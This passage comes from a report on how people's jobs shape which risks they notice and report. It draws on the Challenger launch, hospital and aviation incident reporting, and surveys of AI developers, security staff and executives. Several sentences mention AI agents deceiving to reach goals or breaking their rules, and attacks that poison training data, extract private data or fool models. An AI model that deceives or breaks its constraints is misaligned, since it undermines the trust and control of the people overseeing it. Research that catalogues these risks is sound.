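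A shift like that can reverse a decision even if nobody's estimate of the risk changes. Suppose someone thinks a joint has a 20% chance of failing. They should say no if the rule is to launch only with strong evidence of safety, but they might say yes if the rule is to launch unless there is strong evidence of danger. A developer and a product manager who disagree about releasing an AI agent may be applying different rules to the same estimate. If so, arguing about the estimate won't resolve their disagreement.

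It's hard to say how much rewards contributed to Lund's decision. Thiokol had an obvious reason to please NASA, an important customer, but Lund was also under pressure from his superiors and had little time. Other evidence on rewards is only suggestive. In the study of restaurant acquisitions, the vice-presidents tended to be more optimistic than the finance chiefs, as one would expect if completing deals helped their careers. Starbuck and Mezias cite a review of many organisations by Payne and Pugh (1976), in which people of higher status generally viewed their organisation more favourably. They may have had more to gain from thinking well of it, but senior people also tend to have better working conditions and may be senior partly because they liked the organisation enough to stay.

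### What people get to hear

The people who made the final decision to launch *Challenger* knew much less than the engineers did. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they were unaware of recent problems with the O-rings. They also did not know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (about 12°C), or that its engineers still objected after its managers reversed that advice. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

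NASA's safety staff were missing from the discussion as well. The commission was surprised to find that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference between Thiokol and the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either. However good these specialists were at recognising hazards, they had no chance to comment on the risk to this launch.

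Lack of information doesn't explain everyone's behaviour, though. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, describes how the engineers' warning reached both Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers, who rejected calls for a delay. The commission concluded that managers at both organisations knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and had failed to inform senior shuttle officials. Those officials might have stopped the launch if someone had told them, but more information would probably have made little difference to the middle managers, who had already heard the warning and gone ahead.

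What people hear from colleagues may also matter more than their own career. *Determinants of Executive Beliefs* found that the influence of fellow executives explained senior executives' beliefs better than the departments in which they had worked. If AI companies are similar, a security engineer who moves to a product team could gradually adopt the team's outlook without any change in training or targets. Two people with the same title on different teams might then worry about quite different things, which would be hard to detect in a survey that records only job titles.

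Information is probably the easiest of these influences for a company to change. A developer who has never seen a malicious email sent to the refund agent could start reading the security team's incident reports tomorrow. Changing what earns the developer a bonus would take longer and meet more resistance.

### Do people change, or do they choose?

These explanations assume that a job changes what a person notices, but people may instead choose jobs that fit what they already notice. Studies of scientists are useful here because they compare people with similar training but different employers.

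*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed toxicologists and members of the public about the risks of chemicals. Toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. A broad difference in training is unlikely to explain this, since all of them were toxicologists. Industry toxicologists may have an interest in thinking that their employers' products are safe. They may also know more about those products, including unpublished test results, so their view could be the better informed one. And a toxicologist who considers most chemicals dangerous might not apply to a chemical company.

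Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, used a survey of about a thousand scientists to compare views on nuclear power and nuclear waste by employer and discipline. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those working as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories. Life scientists also saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers.

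The difference between disciplines may come from training, since biologists learn what radiation does to living tissue and engineers learn how to contain it. But people also choose their discipline, often as teenagers, and those who worry about the environment may be more drawn to biology than to nuclear engineering. Comparing scientists within one discipline removes this selection effect, but not any that occurred when they chose an employer.

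A comparison of AI researchers at companies and universities would have the same ambiguity. If the company researchers were less worried about a risk, they might have been reassured by tests that outsiders never see, influenced by their salaries, or less worried before they joined. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, even with many respondents.

### How to separate the two

A company could make a start by testing people on the day they join and again a year later. Suppose that new security engineers find five of an agent's ten known hazards on their first day, while new developers find four. After a year, the security engineers find seven and the developers 4.5. The gap has grown from 1 to 2.5, and it splits like this:

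7 − 4.5 = (5 − 4) + [(7 − 5) − (4.5 − 4)] = 1 + 1.5

The gap of one hazard on the first day can't be due to the new job, so it reflects selection and whatever people learned earlier in their careers. The other 1.5 is how much more the security engineers improved than the developers did. Subtracting the developers' improvement matters because everyone may do better the second time just from having taken a similar test before.

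Even then, the role might not account for all of the 1.5. The company may have hired security engineers who learn faster and would have improved more in any job. Also, if the security engineers who find the fewest hazards tend to quit during the year, the group's average will rise even if nobody has improved. The company should therefore compare the first and second scores of the same people, and try to test leavers before they go.

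A lottery would deal with the problem of choice more directly. If 128 developers volunteered for a six-month placement with the security team, the company could pick 64 of them at random. The two groups should then be alike on average in talent, attitudes and training. If the developers who did the placement later found more hazards than those who stayed, and the gap was too large to be luck, the placement would be the cause. If the number of hazards each person finds has a standard deviation of two, groups of this size would give the company about an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of one hazard. Detecting a difference of half a hazard as reliably would take about 250 people in each group.

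The result would apply only to developers willing to volunteer, and six months may be too short to reproduce the effects of a career. Still, the experiment would test the effect of the job much more directly than asking reviewers to adopt a security engineer's viewpoint for an afternoon. Researchers should ask participants to list every hazard they can find before asking which is the most serious, since Beyer and colleagues' work suggests that how people rank problems can hide how many they noticed.

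The company could also use the developers who stay behind to find out which part of the job changes what people notice. It could randomly assign some to receive the security team's incident reports, some to learn a list of common attacks, and some to earn a bonus for each real hazard they find. This would take more volunteers, because each group has to be large enough to compare with the others. But if the developers who only read the reports improved as much as those who spent six months with the security team, the company could share the reports with everyone instead of moving people between jobs.

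## Who reports what they notice, and who stays silent?

Nurses file far more incident reports than doctors, and this doesn't seem to be because doctors notice less. An incident is an event that harmed a patient or could have. Hospitals are good for studying reporting because researchers can often sort reports by profession. All the evidence in this section comes from hospitals and aviation, so applying it to AI practitioners is an inference.

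### Doctors and nurses

*Medical Error Reporting among healthcare workers in a Kenyan tertiary level hospital* surveyed 372 staff about whether they had encountered a medical error in the past two years and what they had done about it. Of the doctors, 80.4% had encountered one, compared with 63.1% of the nurses. But only 24.4% of those doctors had used the hospital's official form, compared with 72.9% of those nurses. These figures imply that about 20% of all the doctors had encountered an error and used the form, compared with 46% of all the nurses.

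Nearly two-thirds of the doctors who encountered an error told someone about it informally, but such conversations don't end up in a database.

The nurses in the survey filed 473 forms and the doctors 132, but there were about twice as many nurses, so the average nurse filed less than twice as many forms as the average doctor. The professions differed mainly because a smaller share of doctors ever filed a form. The few doctors who did filed six each on average, slightly more than the nurses who did.

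The same caution applies to a much larger American study, *Error and Adverse Events Reporting* (Rowin, Lucier and colleagues, 2007), which analysed 266,224 reports from 29 hospitals and a long-term care facility. Nurses filed 45.3% of them, doctors 1.1% and other staff the rest. Nurses therefore filed about 41 reports for every one from a doctor, though hospitals don't have nearly 41 times as many nurses as doctors. Some of the gap may exist because the reporting system was for employees, and many doctors who treat patients in American hospitals are not employed there.

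The doctors also reported a narrower range of events. They reported more often as the harm to the patient increased, but less often when the patient died, while nurses reported at a similar rate whatever the harm. Perhaps doctors assume someone will investigate a death anyway, or worry more about lawsuits.

*Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia. Almost everyone knew that their hospital had a reporting system, but only about 64% of the doctors had ever used it, compared with 89% of the nurses. Every senior nurse had filed a report, compared with 89% of junior nurses. Among doctors, the senior ones were less likely to have filed one, at 58% compared with 85% of their juniors. This is surprising because senior doctors have had many more years in which to file a report. Evans and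 colleagues suggest that they may leave the reporting to their juniors. Rowin and colleagues found the reverse in American teaching hospitals, where trainee doctors reported at a lower rate than fully qualified ones.

Doctors and nurses in the Australian survey both reported patients' falls most often and pressure sores, which develop slowly when someone lies in one position for too long, least often. People on building sites also tend to overlook hazards that cause harm slowly. Only 42% of the doctors and 42% of the nurses thought that staff should always report a drug error caught before it reached the patient.

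Evidence on less serious incidents is mixed. One survey described in the systematic review *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* found nurses three times as likely as doctors to report events that caused no harm. Yet in the Australian survey, more nurses than doctors saw no point in reporting near misses. Both results can be true, because people may file reports they doubt are useful. The surveys also asked about different kinds of event, since a near miss may never reach the patient, while a harmless event can.

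Nurses don't report everything either. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a recent review, includes a survey of 1,380 nurses in Taiwan. Just under half were committed to reporting errors voluntarily, and 41% were committed to reporting near misses.

### What stops people from reporting

Evans and colleagues gave staff a list of 19 possible reasons for not reporting. These are some of the reasons, with the percentage of each profession that agreed.

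| Reason | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| I never get feedback on what happens next | 57.7 | 61.8 |
| The form takes too long | 54.2 | 44.1 |
| The incident was too trivial | 51.2 | 41.2 |
| I don't know whose responsibility it is to report | 37.9 | 10.8 |
| I see no point in reporting a near miss | 36.0 | 49.0 |
| Discussing it with the person involved is enough | 24.9 | 11.5 |
| I am worried about disciplinary action | 8.3 | 18.1 |

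These doctors reported less than the nurses did. They were more likely to not know whose responsibility it was to report, and more likely to settle things privately. Only 43% could say how to get the reporting form, compared with 88% of nurses. Fear of punishment can't explain why the doctors reported less, because the nurses were about twice as likely to worry about it.

Hospitals seem to treat reporting as part of a nurse's job more than a doctor's. An unspoken expectation that nurses would take the lead was a recurring theme in the interviews for *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents*. Doctors' attitudes to error may matter too. The specialists interviewed for *Beyond Blame*, a British study, said that blame discouraged reporting, but they also commonly accepted errors as inevitable, which gives them less reason to report them.

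Doctors and nurses may also come across different incidents. Lawton and Parker (2002), in *Barriers to incident reporting in a healthcare system*, avoided this problem by asking 315 doctors, nurses and midwives about the same nine situations. Evans and colleagues cite that study to support their finding that few doctors report formally. But people's answers about an imaginary colleague's mistake may not match what they do on a busy ward.

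Fear seems to matter more in some places than in others. About 21% of the Australian doctors and nurses worried about being sued, compared with 59% of the cancer-care staff surveyed for *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*. The Australian system gave reporters legal immunity, which may have reduced this fear, although the surveys were also many years apart. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that some staff may have played down their fears in case someone identified them.

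### Managers' ratings of safety

Hospital managers rate patient safety higher than nurses do. *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Hare, Tapia and colleagues, 2022) compiled results from 400 American hospitals, including answers from 15,322 managers and senior leaders and 65,152 nurses. On average, 80% of the managers rated patient safety in their own unit as excellent or very good, compared with 59% of the nurses and 64% of the doctors.

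The survey covered ten aspects of safety culture, and managers were more positive than nurses about nine of them. Both groups averaged 65% on the tenth, how well staff pass on information when shifts change or patients move. The widest gap was over whether the hospital's management supports patient safety, which managers might be expected to rate generously. Managers averaged 78% and nurses 56%.

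Managers were also more likely than nurses (80% compared with 60%) to say that staff did not feel their mistakes were held against them. A manager who believes that staff can speak freely may take a low number of reports as good news and never ask whether people are keeping quiet.

In the previous year, 64% of managers had reported at least one event, compared with 61% of nurses, 43% of doctors and 21% of support staff, so the managers' confidence doesn't seem to come from ignoring the reporting system. Filing reports may be part of their job, though. Distance from patients may explain more of the difference in ratings, because staff without direct patient contact also rated safety more highly than those with it (75% against 64%). Similarly, miners who worked closest to a hazard rated it as more dangerous.

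As with construction managers and workers, there is no independent measure of who is right. The hospitals also volunteered their data, and AHRQ, the government agency that collects the surveys, warns on its *SOPS Hospital Database* page that these hospitals don't represent American hospitals as a whole.

### Why better wards can record more errors

In the 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson tested whether hospital teams with better leadership and working relationships made fewer drug errors, and found that they appeared to make more. According to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They used patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports from staff. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, and tended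 to be higher in units where staff thought highly of the nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74).

Edmondson attributed this to staff in well-led units being more willing to admit mistakes. The pattern persisted when she allowed for the severity of patients' illness, so sicker patients didn't explain it. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

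How investigators learned of each error also supports Edmondson's explanation. Good coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors found only because someone volunteered them, and only 0.31 with errors that also turned up in the charts. If well-led units had been making more mistakes, the charts should have shown it too. But with only eight units, the difference between the two correlations could be luck. Edmondson also warned that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so they can't show that open units were safer.

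More recent evidence points the same way. Press Ganey (2026), which provides staff surveys and a safety-reporting platform to hospitals, found that facilities reporting at or above the expected rate were over eight times as likely to rank in the top quarter for learning from mistakes and teamwork. This finding deserves caution because the company has an interest in hospitals reporting more, and because good teamwork could be the cause of the reporting, its result, or both.

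### What a lopsided database looks like

Suppose the nurses at a hospital notice 200 hazards in a year and the doctors notice 200 different ones. The nurses report 60% of theirs and the doctors report 15%. The nurses mostly notice bedside hazards, such as slippery floors, while the doctors mostly notice hazards involving prescriptions or surgery.

| Hazards | Nurses notice | Nurses report | Doctors notice | Doctors report | Total reports |
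|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside | 160 | 96 | 40 | 6 | 102 |
| Prescriptions and surgery | 40 | 24 | 160 | 24 | 48 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 200 | 30 | 150 |

Staff noticed 200 bedside hazards and 200 hazards in prescriptions and surgery. Someone who has only the database would think that bedside hazards are about twice as common, and that nurses notice four times as many hazards as doctors. The hospital might then spend its safety budget on better floors while dangerous prescriptions continue.

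Now suppose the hospital persuades its doctors to report 30% of what they notice. Reports about prescriptions and surgery rise from 48 to 72, although nothing has become more dangerous. An executive who judges safety by the number of reports might conclude that surgeons have become careless.

If the hospital knew the reporting rates, it could correct the figures by dividing the nurses' reports by 0.6 and the doctors' by 0.15, which gives 200 for each. But it has no record of the hazards that nobody reported. Investigators could check a sample of patients' charts, as Edmondson's colleagues did, but charts rarely mention near misses.

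*Hospital incident reporting systems often miss physician high-risk procedure and prescribing errors* analyzes 1,000 incident reports from two American hospitals. Doctors filed very few of them, and the reports rarely covered errors in prescribing or high-risk procedures, which usually cause most of the harm. An AI company's incident log could mislead in the same way if developers log most of the risks they notice but lawyers only mention theirs in meetings.

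### How aviation gets people to report

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, a safety newsletter, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

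The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill that gap. NASA runs it and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, helps pay for it, so people don't have to confess to the agency that can punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else.

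NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what a reporter gets in return. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- They broke the rule by accident.
- The event involved no crime or crash and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.
- They sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

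NASA also removes names and other identifying details, returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.

Airline pilots file most of the reports. They have a strong incentive, since straying from an assigned altitude can break the rules and filing a report can protect them from having their licence suspended. The Australian doctors also had legal protection, but few feared punishment, so it may have given them little reason to file. Air traffic controllers can also report to NASA, but a separate programme protects them (NASA, 2017). The same slides list about 619,000 pilots and 14,000 controllers in the United States, so pilots would file 43 times as many reports even if both groups were equally likely to file.

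Changes in the number of reports the system receives have not been a good guide to how dangerous flights were. Reports rose 22-fold, from about 400 a month in the system's early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, while airline travel became much safer. They fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and had almost returned to their 2019 level by 2023.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends alerts to organisations that can. It has issued more than 7,400 since 1976. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to repaint, enlarge and move the "X" on a disused stretch of pavement so that pilots wouldn't mistake the pavement for a taxiway.

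## Which AI risks do people in different jobs name?

Developers who build AI agents mostly name risks that could make their product fail, such as wrong answers or leaked data, and few bring up job losses or unfairness. It's harder to tell how people in other jobs differ, because researchers have rarely asked people in several jobs the same questions about AI risk. Unlike the studies from mines and hospitals, the studies in this section looked at AI practitioners directly, but few if any of those practitioners worked at frontier AI companies.

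### A survey of many jobs

The broadest comparison is *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025), which surveyed 414 people in 43 countries. The respondents came from online forums and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About three-quarters had experience developing AI, and the results below are for that group.

Baldwin and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with nine ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, and which of these they considered when developing AI. They didn't ask people in each job to list the risks they saw, so the answers are only a rough guide to which hazards someone would notice. A manager might know the principle of fairness well and still not notice that a hiring tool rejects older applicants.

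Managers were the most familiar with the principles. In their work they tended to consider human rights, non-discrimination, fairness and preventing harm, while researchers and ethicists focused on accountability. Testers and security staff considered little besides privacy. Security staff were also the least familiar with most of the principles, though not with privacy or preventing harm.

The differences in average familiarity could be due to chance, because gaps this large would occur about one time in ten even if job made no difference. Familiarity with AI laws and standards differed clearly by job, however. Managers reported the most, and testers and security staff the least. Managers may overstate what they know, though, because companies expect them to know about AI laws and standards.

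Baldwin and colleagues also asked how often people considered ethical principles in their work. The table shows the share in each job who did so at least occasionally.

| Job | People with AI development experience | Consider ethics at least occasionally |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and IT maintenance staff | 20 | 92% |
| Security and privacy staff | 13 | 92% |
| Managers | 62 | 92% |
| Researchers and ethicists | 25 | 90% |
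| Developers | 142 | 85% |
| Requirements analysts | 39 | 75% |

Testers and security staff knew relatively little about most of the principles but were as likely as managers to consider them. These findings are compatible, because someone who thinks about privacy every day and never about fairness can truthfully answer "always". Some of the groups are also very small, and one different answer would change the security staff's figure by about eight points. Requirements analysts, who write down what a system has to do, came last. This is hard to reconcile with Baldwin and colleagues' description of them as relatively proactive about building ethics into development.

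Other differences in the survey arose partly because people in different jobs got different questions. Developers answered a question about how they reduced bias, and 60% said they evaluated the model's results. Security staff answered one about how their companies dealt with security and privacy risks, and 11 out of 12 chose access controls. We can't conclude from these answers that only developers think about bias.

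### Knowledge and habits

People in the same job differed from each other much more than the jobs differed on average. To measure this, Baldwin and colleagues split the variation in people's answers into two parts. Call the variation between jobs *B* and the variation among people who share a job *W*. The proportion that lies between jobs is then

B ÷ (B + W)

This came to 2.9% for familiarity with the principles and 15.5% for how often people considered them. If the answers follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, two people in different jobs would on average differ only 1.5% more in familiarity than two people in the same job, and about 9% more in how often they considered the principles. A person's job therefore predicts how often they consider the principles slightly better than how familiar they are with them, but it predicts both weakly.

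Baldwin and colleagues found that people's knowledge of AI laws and standards explained 17.4% of the variation in how often they considered ethics, and adding their job raised the total to 27.8%. Job may matter beyond knowledge because anyone can read about fairness, but only some jobs involve writing guidelines or checking training data.

The 15.5% figure is imprecise because it comes from only six groups of jobs. A second analysis, which picked the most useful predictors from a long list, picked only three, and job was not among them, although Baldwin and colleagues also cite this analysis as showing that job is a major predictor of practice. Even if the 15.5% figure is right, it supports only the claim that job predicts what people do, not that job causes it, since people who care about ethics may seek out jobs that involve it.

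### What developers of AI agents name

Lee and colleagues' interviews with 35 IBM developers are the best evidence of what one group of AI practitioners worries about. All 35 had tried to address risks in AI agents. The table shows how many raised each risk.

| Risk | Developers (out of 35) |
|---|---|
| The model is inaccurate | 19 |
| Nobody can explain or trace what the agent did | 16 |
| The agent leaks company secrets or personal data | 14 |
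| The tools and data connected to the agent are open to attack or damage | 10 |
| The agent breaks its rules | 8 |
| It is unclear who is accountable for the agent's actions | 8 |
| The agent's behaviour is hard to reproduce | 8 |
| Errors compound from one step to the next | 7 |
| Delays compound from one step to the next | 4 |
| An attacker takes over the agent | 3 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to wider harms such as job displacement and the loss of users' privacy. Developers did worry about privacy, since leaks were their third most common concern, but they seem to have thought of it mainly as something a faulty product might breach. They said less about how an agent that works perfectly might still need to read a user's emails and watch their activity all day.

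Lee and colleagues' interview design probably made wider harms even less prominent. Before each interview, the developer picked the three principles that most concerned them from a list of eight. About 70% picked performance and testing, and about half picked privacy and security. Fewer than five picked fairness, and fewer than five picked wellbeing, which included effects on jobs. Each developer then ranked five risks that Lee and colleagues had selected from those under the developer's chosen principles. A developer who hadn't picked wellbeing therefore never had to compare job losses with, say, a slow response.

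The same applies to misaligned actions, a category that included agents using deception to reach their goals. It came under human-centred values, which hardly anyone picked. But eight developers worried that agents would break their rules, and one complained that "the constraints are not really constraints". An alignment researcher might well call that misalignment. Studies that count the risks people name can exaggerate the differences between jobs if people use different words for the same hazard.

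### How the developers ranked risks

When the developers explained their rankings, they mostly talked about consequences for the product and the business. Fourteen considered how well the agent would do its task, and 13 considered whether people would want to use it. Twelve thought about how bad a failure would be after release, 11 about breaking regulations, and nine about clients' concerns or business goals. One gave a low ranking to the risk that someone might exploit users' trust in the agent, because the issue was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

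Some practitioners ranked a risk higher because nobody fully understood how to fix it. One developer prioritized leaks of company data for this reason, since an agent can leak information in many unpredictable ways.

But fixing a risk competed with other work. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work that safeguards require, and 12 said safeguards could make the agent perform worse. Restricting an agent's tools, for instance, makes it safer but less useful.

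Fifteen developers described taking limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their own role. One had built an agent that answered questions about credit cards. The developer said mistakes were intolerable because they could break regulations and cost users heavily, but also called regulatory matters "not really my concern". A questionnaire about only the risk's seriousness would have missed that the developer thought managing it was someone else's job.

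The developers may also have focused on products because Lee and colleagues asked how important each risk was for their own agent, much as the mining researchers asked workers about hazards they met in their own jobs. A lawyer or product manager asked the same question might also have talked about the business. Lee and colleagues contrast the developers with the public, whose top concerns in a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries included jobs and privacy. But people may worry about what AI will do to employment in general without thinking that one customer-service agent will change it much.

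It's also unclear how far the results apply to other developers. All 35 worked at one company and had experience of addressing risks, so they were probably more aware of risks than most. The study also used the word *developer* broadly enough to include a demand strategist.

### Engineers and attacks on models

People who build machine-learning models have often known little about how attackers could exploit those models. An attacker might corrupt a model's training data, extract private information from the model, or alter an input to fool it. Criminals have used altered inputs to get past a facial recognition system at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, and impersonate their victims.

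Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people, mostly data scientists and data engineers, for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. Nearly half had not heard of attacks on machine learning models, and only one had ever put a defence in place. None reported monitoring their models for attacks. Some knew that training data could leak but had not considered that a trained model could leak too.

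Mink and colleagues' study came closer to measuring hazard recognition than the IBM interviews did, because they didn't mention security when recruiting and asked people about their projects before bringing it up. Their results are more than three years old, though, and awareness may have improved since. Attacks came up often in the IBM interviews, but those developers had seen lists of risks beforehand, so the two studies can't show how much awareness has changed.

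Only one person in Mink and colleagues' study recalled an assignment that explicitly required thinking about attacks on models. This data scientist worked on military intelligence, saw such attacks "all the time" and was the only participant to report having colleagues who specialised in machine learning security. Working in defence doesn't necessarily make people alert to attacks, though. Another participant had worked on radar for a defence contractor and still considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields".

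A more recent but very small study suggests that professionals with education or work experience in security are more likely to be concerned about attacks on models. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they had recruited at a cybersecurity conference. They found no such link for a background in machine learning.

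That contrast is weaker than it looks because ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with. The researchers also ran six tests, which makes it more likely that at least one link would appear by chance. After the usual correction for this, the links with security would not be statistically significant. In earlier interviews with 15 people, described in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), ideas about attacks varied widely both among the four who worked in cybersecurity and among the rest, with no clear split between the two groups.

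Security staff may not know how to protect AI models. Kakkad and colleagues cite interviews at 28 organisations in which most machine-learning engineers and most security incident responders lacked the skills to do so. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, only four of 12 security and privacy staff said their companies had them work with AI developers to identify risks. A company could therefore fail to notice an attack on a model even if it has a team that understands models and another that understands attackers.

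### Executives and compliance staff

Executives also seem to worry more about privacy and security than about fairness. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed senior executives at 1,000 large organisations that make, sell or use AI. Given a list of risks, 51% of the executives chose privacy and the handling of data as relevant, 47% cybersecurity and 45% reliability. Only 29% chose fairness and 26% accountability.

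Just 12% of executives chose risks to the organisation or business itself, although IBM's developers often talked about the business. The developers used business consequences to decide how much another risk mattered, and executives may do the same, for example by choosing privacy because a leak would be expensive. The surveys also took place two years apart at different companies, so they can't show whether executives and developers have different priorities.

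The executives' views on responsibility resembled those of some IBM developers. In Reuel and colleagues' survey, 88% of organisations thought that the companies that develop the underlying models should be responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. Those companies can't see everything their customers do with a model, so if the customers all take this view, some risks may go unmanaged.

There is even less evidence on lawyers and compliance staff. No study appears to have asked them and AI developers to list the harms of the same system independently. The same comparison also appears to be missing for experts in the field where the system will be used, such as doctors. The closest work, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; RAI means "responsible AI"), describes an AI impact assessment form that Bogucka and colleagues designed with practitioners and compliance experts. Because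 the groups contributed to the same form, the study doesn't show what each would have missed alone.

Developers would probably struggle to judge some legal risks on their own. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), practitioners tried to sort AI systems into the risk categories of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. They often found this hard, particularly if they weren't experts, and the help they most wanted was access to experts. These findings don't show which other harms a lawyer would name.

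### Do the explanations from other industries fit?

Daily exposure, training, rewards and information could each make people in different jobs notice different risks. Each fits some of the evidence on AI, but none of these studies can separate their effects.

The IBM results fit well with the idea that people name the risks they are exposed to at work. A developer sees an agent give wrong answers every week but may never meet anyone who lost a job to one. However, wrong answers also threaten the developer's targets, so an explanation based on rewards would predict the same list. In Mink and colleagues' study, the two people with defence experience differed in their awareness, which shows that similar surroundings don't always lead to similar awareness, although the two may have met very different problems at work.

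There is some evidence that training affects how much people worry about security risks. It comes from Kakkad and colleagues' survey and from a study by Grosse and colleagues, cited by Mink and colleagues, in which people's knowledge of machine-learning security affected how concerned they were about attacks. General security training may not be enough. Several of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had taken it at work, but it covered topics like passwords and suspicious emails, and none of them had learned about attacks on models from it. People who already worry about attackers may also be more likely to study security, which could explain part of the link between training and concern.

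The clearest evidence that rewards matter is in how people judged and reported risks. IBM's developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's success. One AI researcher in Baldwin and colleagues' survey admitted to lying in papers' ethics statements by repeating in different words that the work posed no risk. The researcher found the section annoying, and a bland statement presumably doesn't keep a paper from being published. Rewards may also indirectly affect which risks people notice, by changing what they learn. One of Mink and colleagues' participants had taken security and privacy courses only because big clients expected it.

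Better information might help some people more than others. After Mink and colleagues explained attacks on models during each interview, several participants wanted to learn more, but others still thought the subject was outside their field.

People's sense of what they are responsible for may matter as much as any of these. The issue came up among IBM's developers, and Mink and colleagues found that companies often left it unclear who should defend a model. Similarly, doctors in the Australian hospitals were more likely than nurses not to know whose responsibility it was to report an incident. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Use AI for Everything*, studied 19 software practitioners who used AI tools and found that some who weren't particularly worried about security or privacy relied on their employers' safeguards. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but it means that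 someone who seems unaware of a risk may be trusting a colleague to handle it.

The table below summarizes the results. "Seldom" means less often than other risks in the same study. Entries based on Baldwin and colleagues are inferred from the principles people considered. None of the studies compared jobs on catastrophic risks.

| Role | Risks named readily | Risks named seldom | Strength of evidence |
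|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of AI agents | Inaccuracy, untraceable actions, data leaks, attacks on connected tools | Job losses, unfairness, wider loss of privacy | Moderate: 35 interviews at one company, no comparison with other jobs |
| Data scientists and data engineers | Leaks of training data | Attacks on the model itself | Moderate but dated: 21 interviews published in 2023 |
| Managers | Unfairness, discrimination, harm to human rights | | Weak: principles considered by 62 people |
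| Requirements analysts | Loss of privacy and lack of transparency, in North America and Europe | | Weak: principles prioritised by fewer than 40 people |
| AI researchers | Lack of accountability | | Weak: principles considered by 25 people, including three ethicists |
| Testers | Loss of privacy | Most other ethical risks | Weak: principles considered by 20 people |
| Security and privacy staff | Loss of privacy, attacks on models | Most other ethical risks | Weak: small surveys of 13 and 12 people |
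| Executives | Loss of privacy, cyberattacks, unreliability | Unfairness, lack of accountability, risks to the business | Moderate: 1,000 organisations, but executives chose from a list |
| Alignment researchers | | | |
| Lawyers and compliance staff | | | |
| Policy staff | | | |

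## What do the main surveys on AI risk find, and who answered them?

The main surveys on AI risk mostly record the views of academics and risk specialists. In one, only 3% of AI researchers named an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, as their biggest worry about AI. In another, the median AI safety leader estimated a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The surveys asked different groups different questions, so the apparent conflict between these results doesn't show how much people's jobs affect their views of AI risk.

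### What worries AI researchers

The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). They invited 99,516 people whose AI papers were posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, and 4,260 of them (about 4%) gave usable answers. The paper's 7.6% response rate includes everyone who started the survey. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or government. The paper came out in March 2026, but people took the survey in June and July 2024, so their answers are more than two years old.

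For one question, people described their single biggest worry about AI in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came 16th, at 3.4%.

That figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate topics. One answer could count under as many as three topics, so adding the percentages could count some people more than once. Between 4% and 10% of people must have named at least one of the four topics. At 10%, worries about advanced AI itself would be about as common as worries about malicious use.

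Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also reports that 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk. Karanam is one of O'Donovan's co-authors and uses the same 3,718 answers, so the article isn't independent confirmation.

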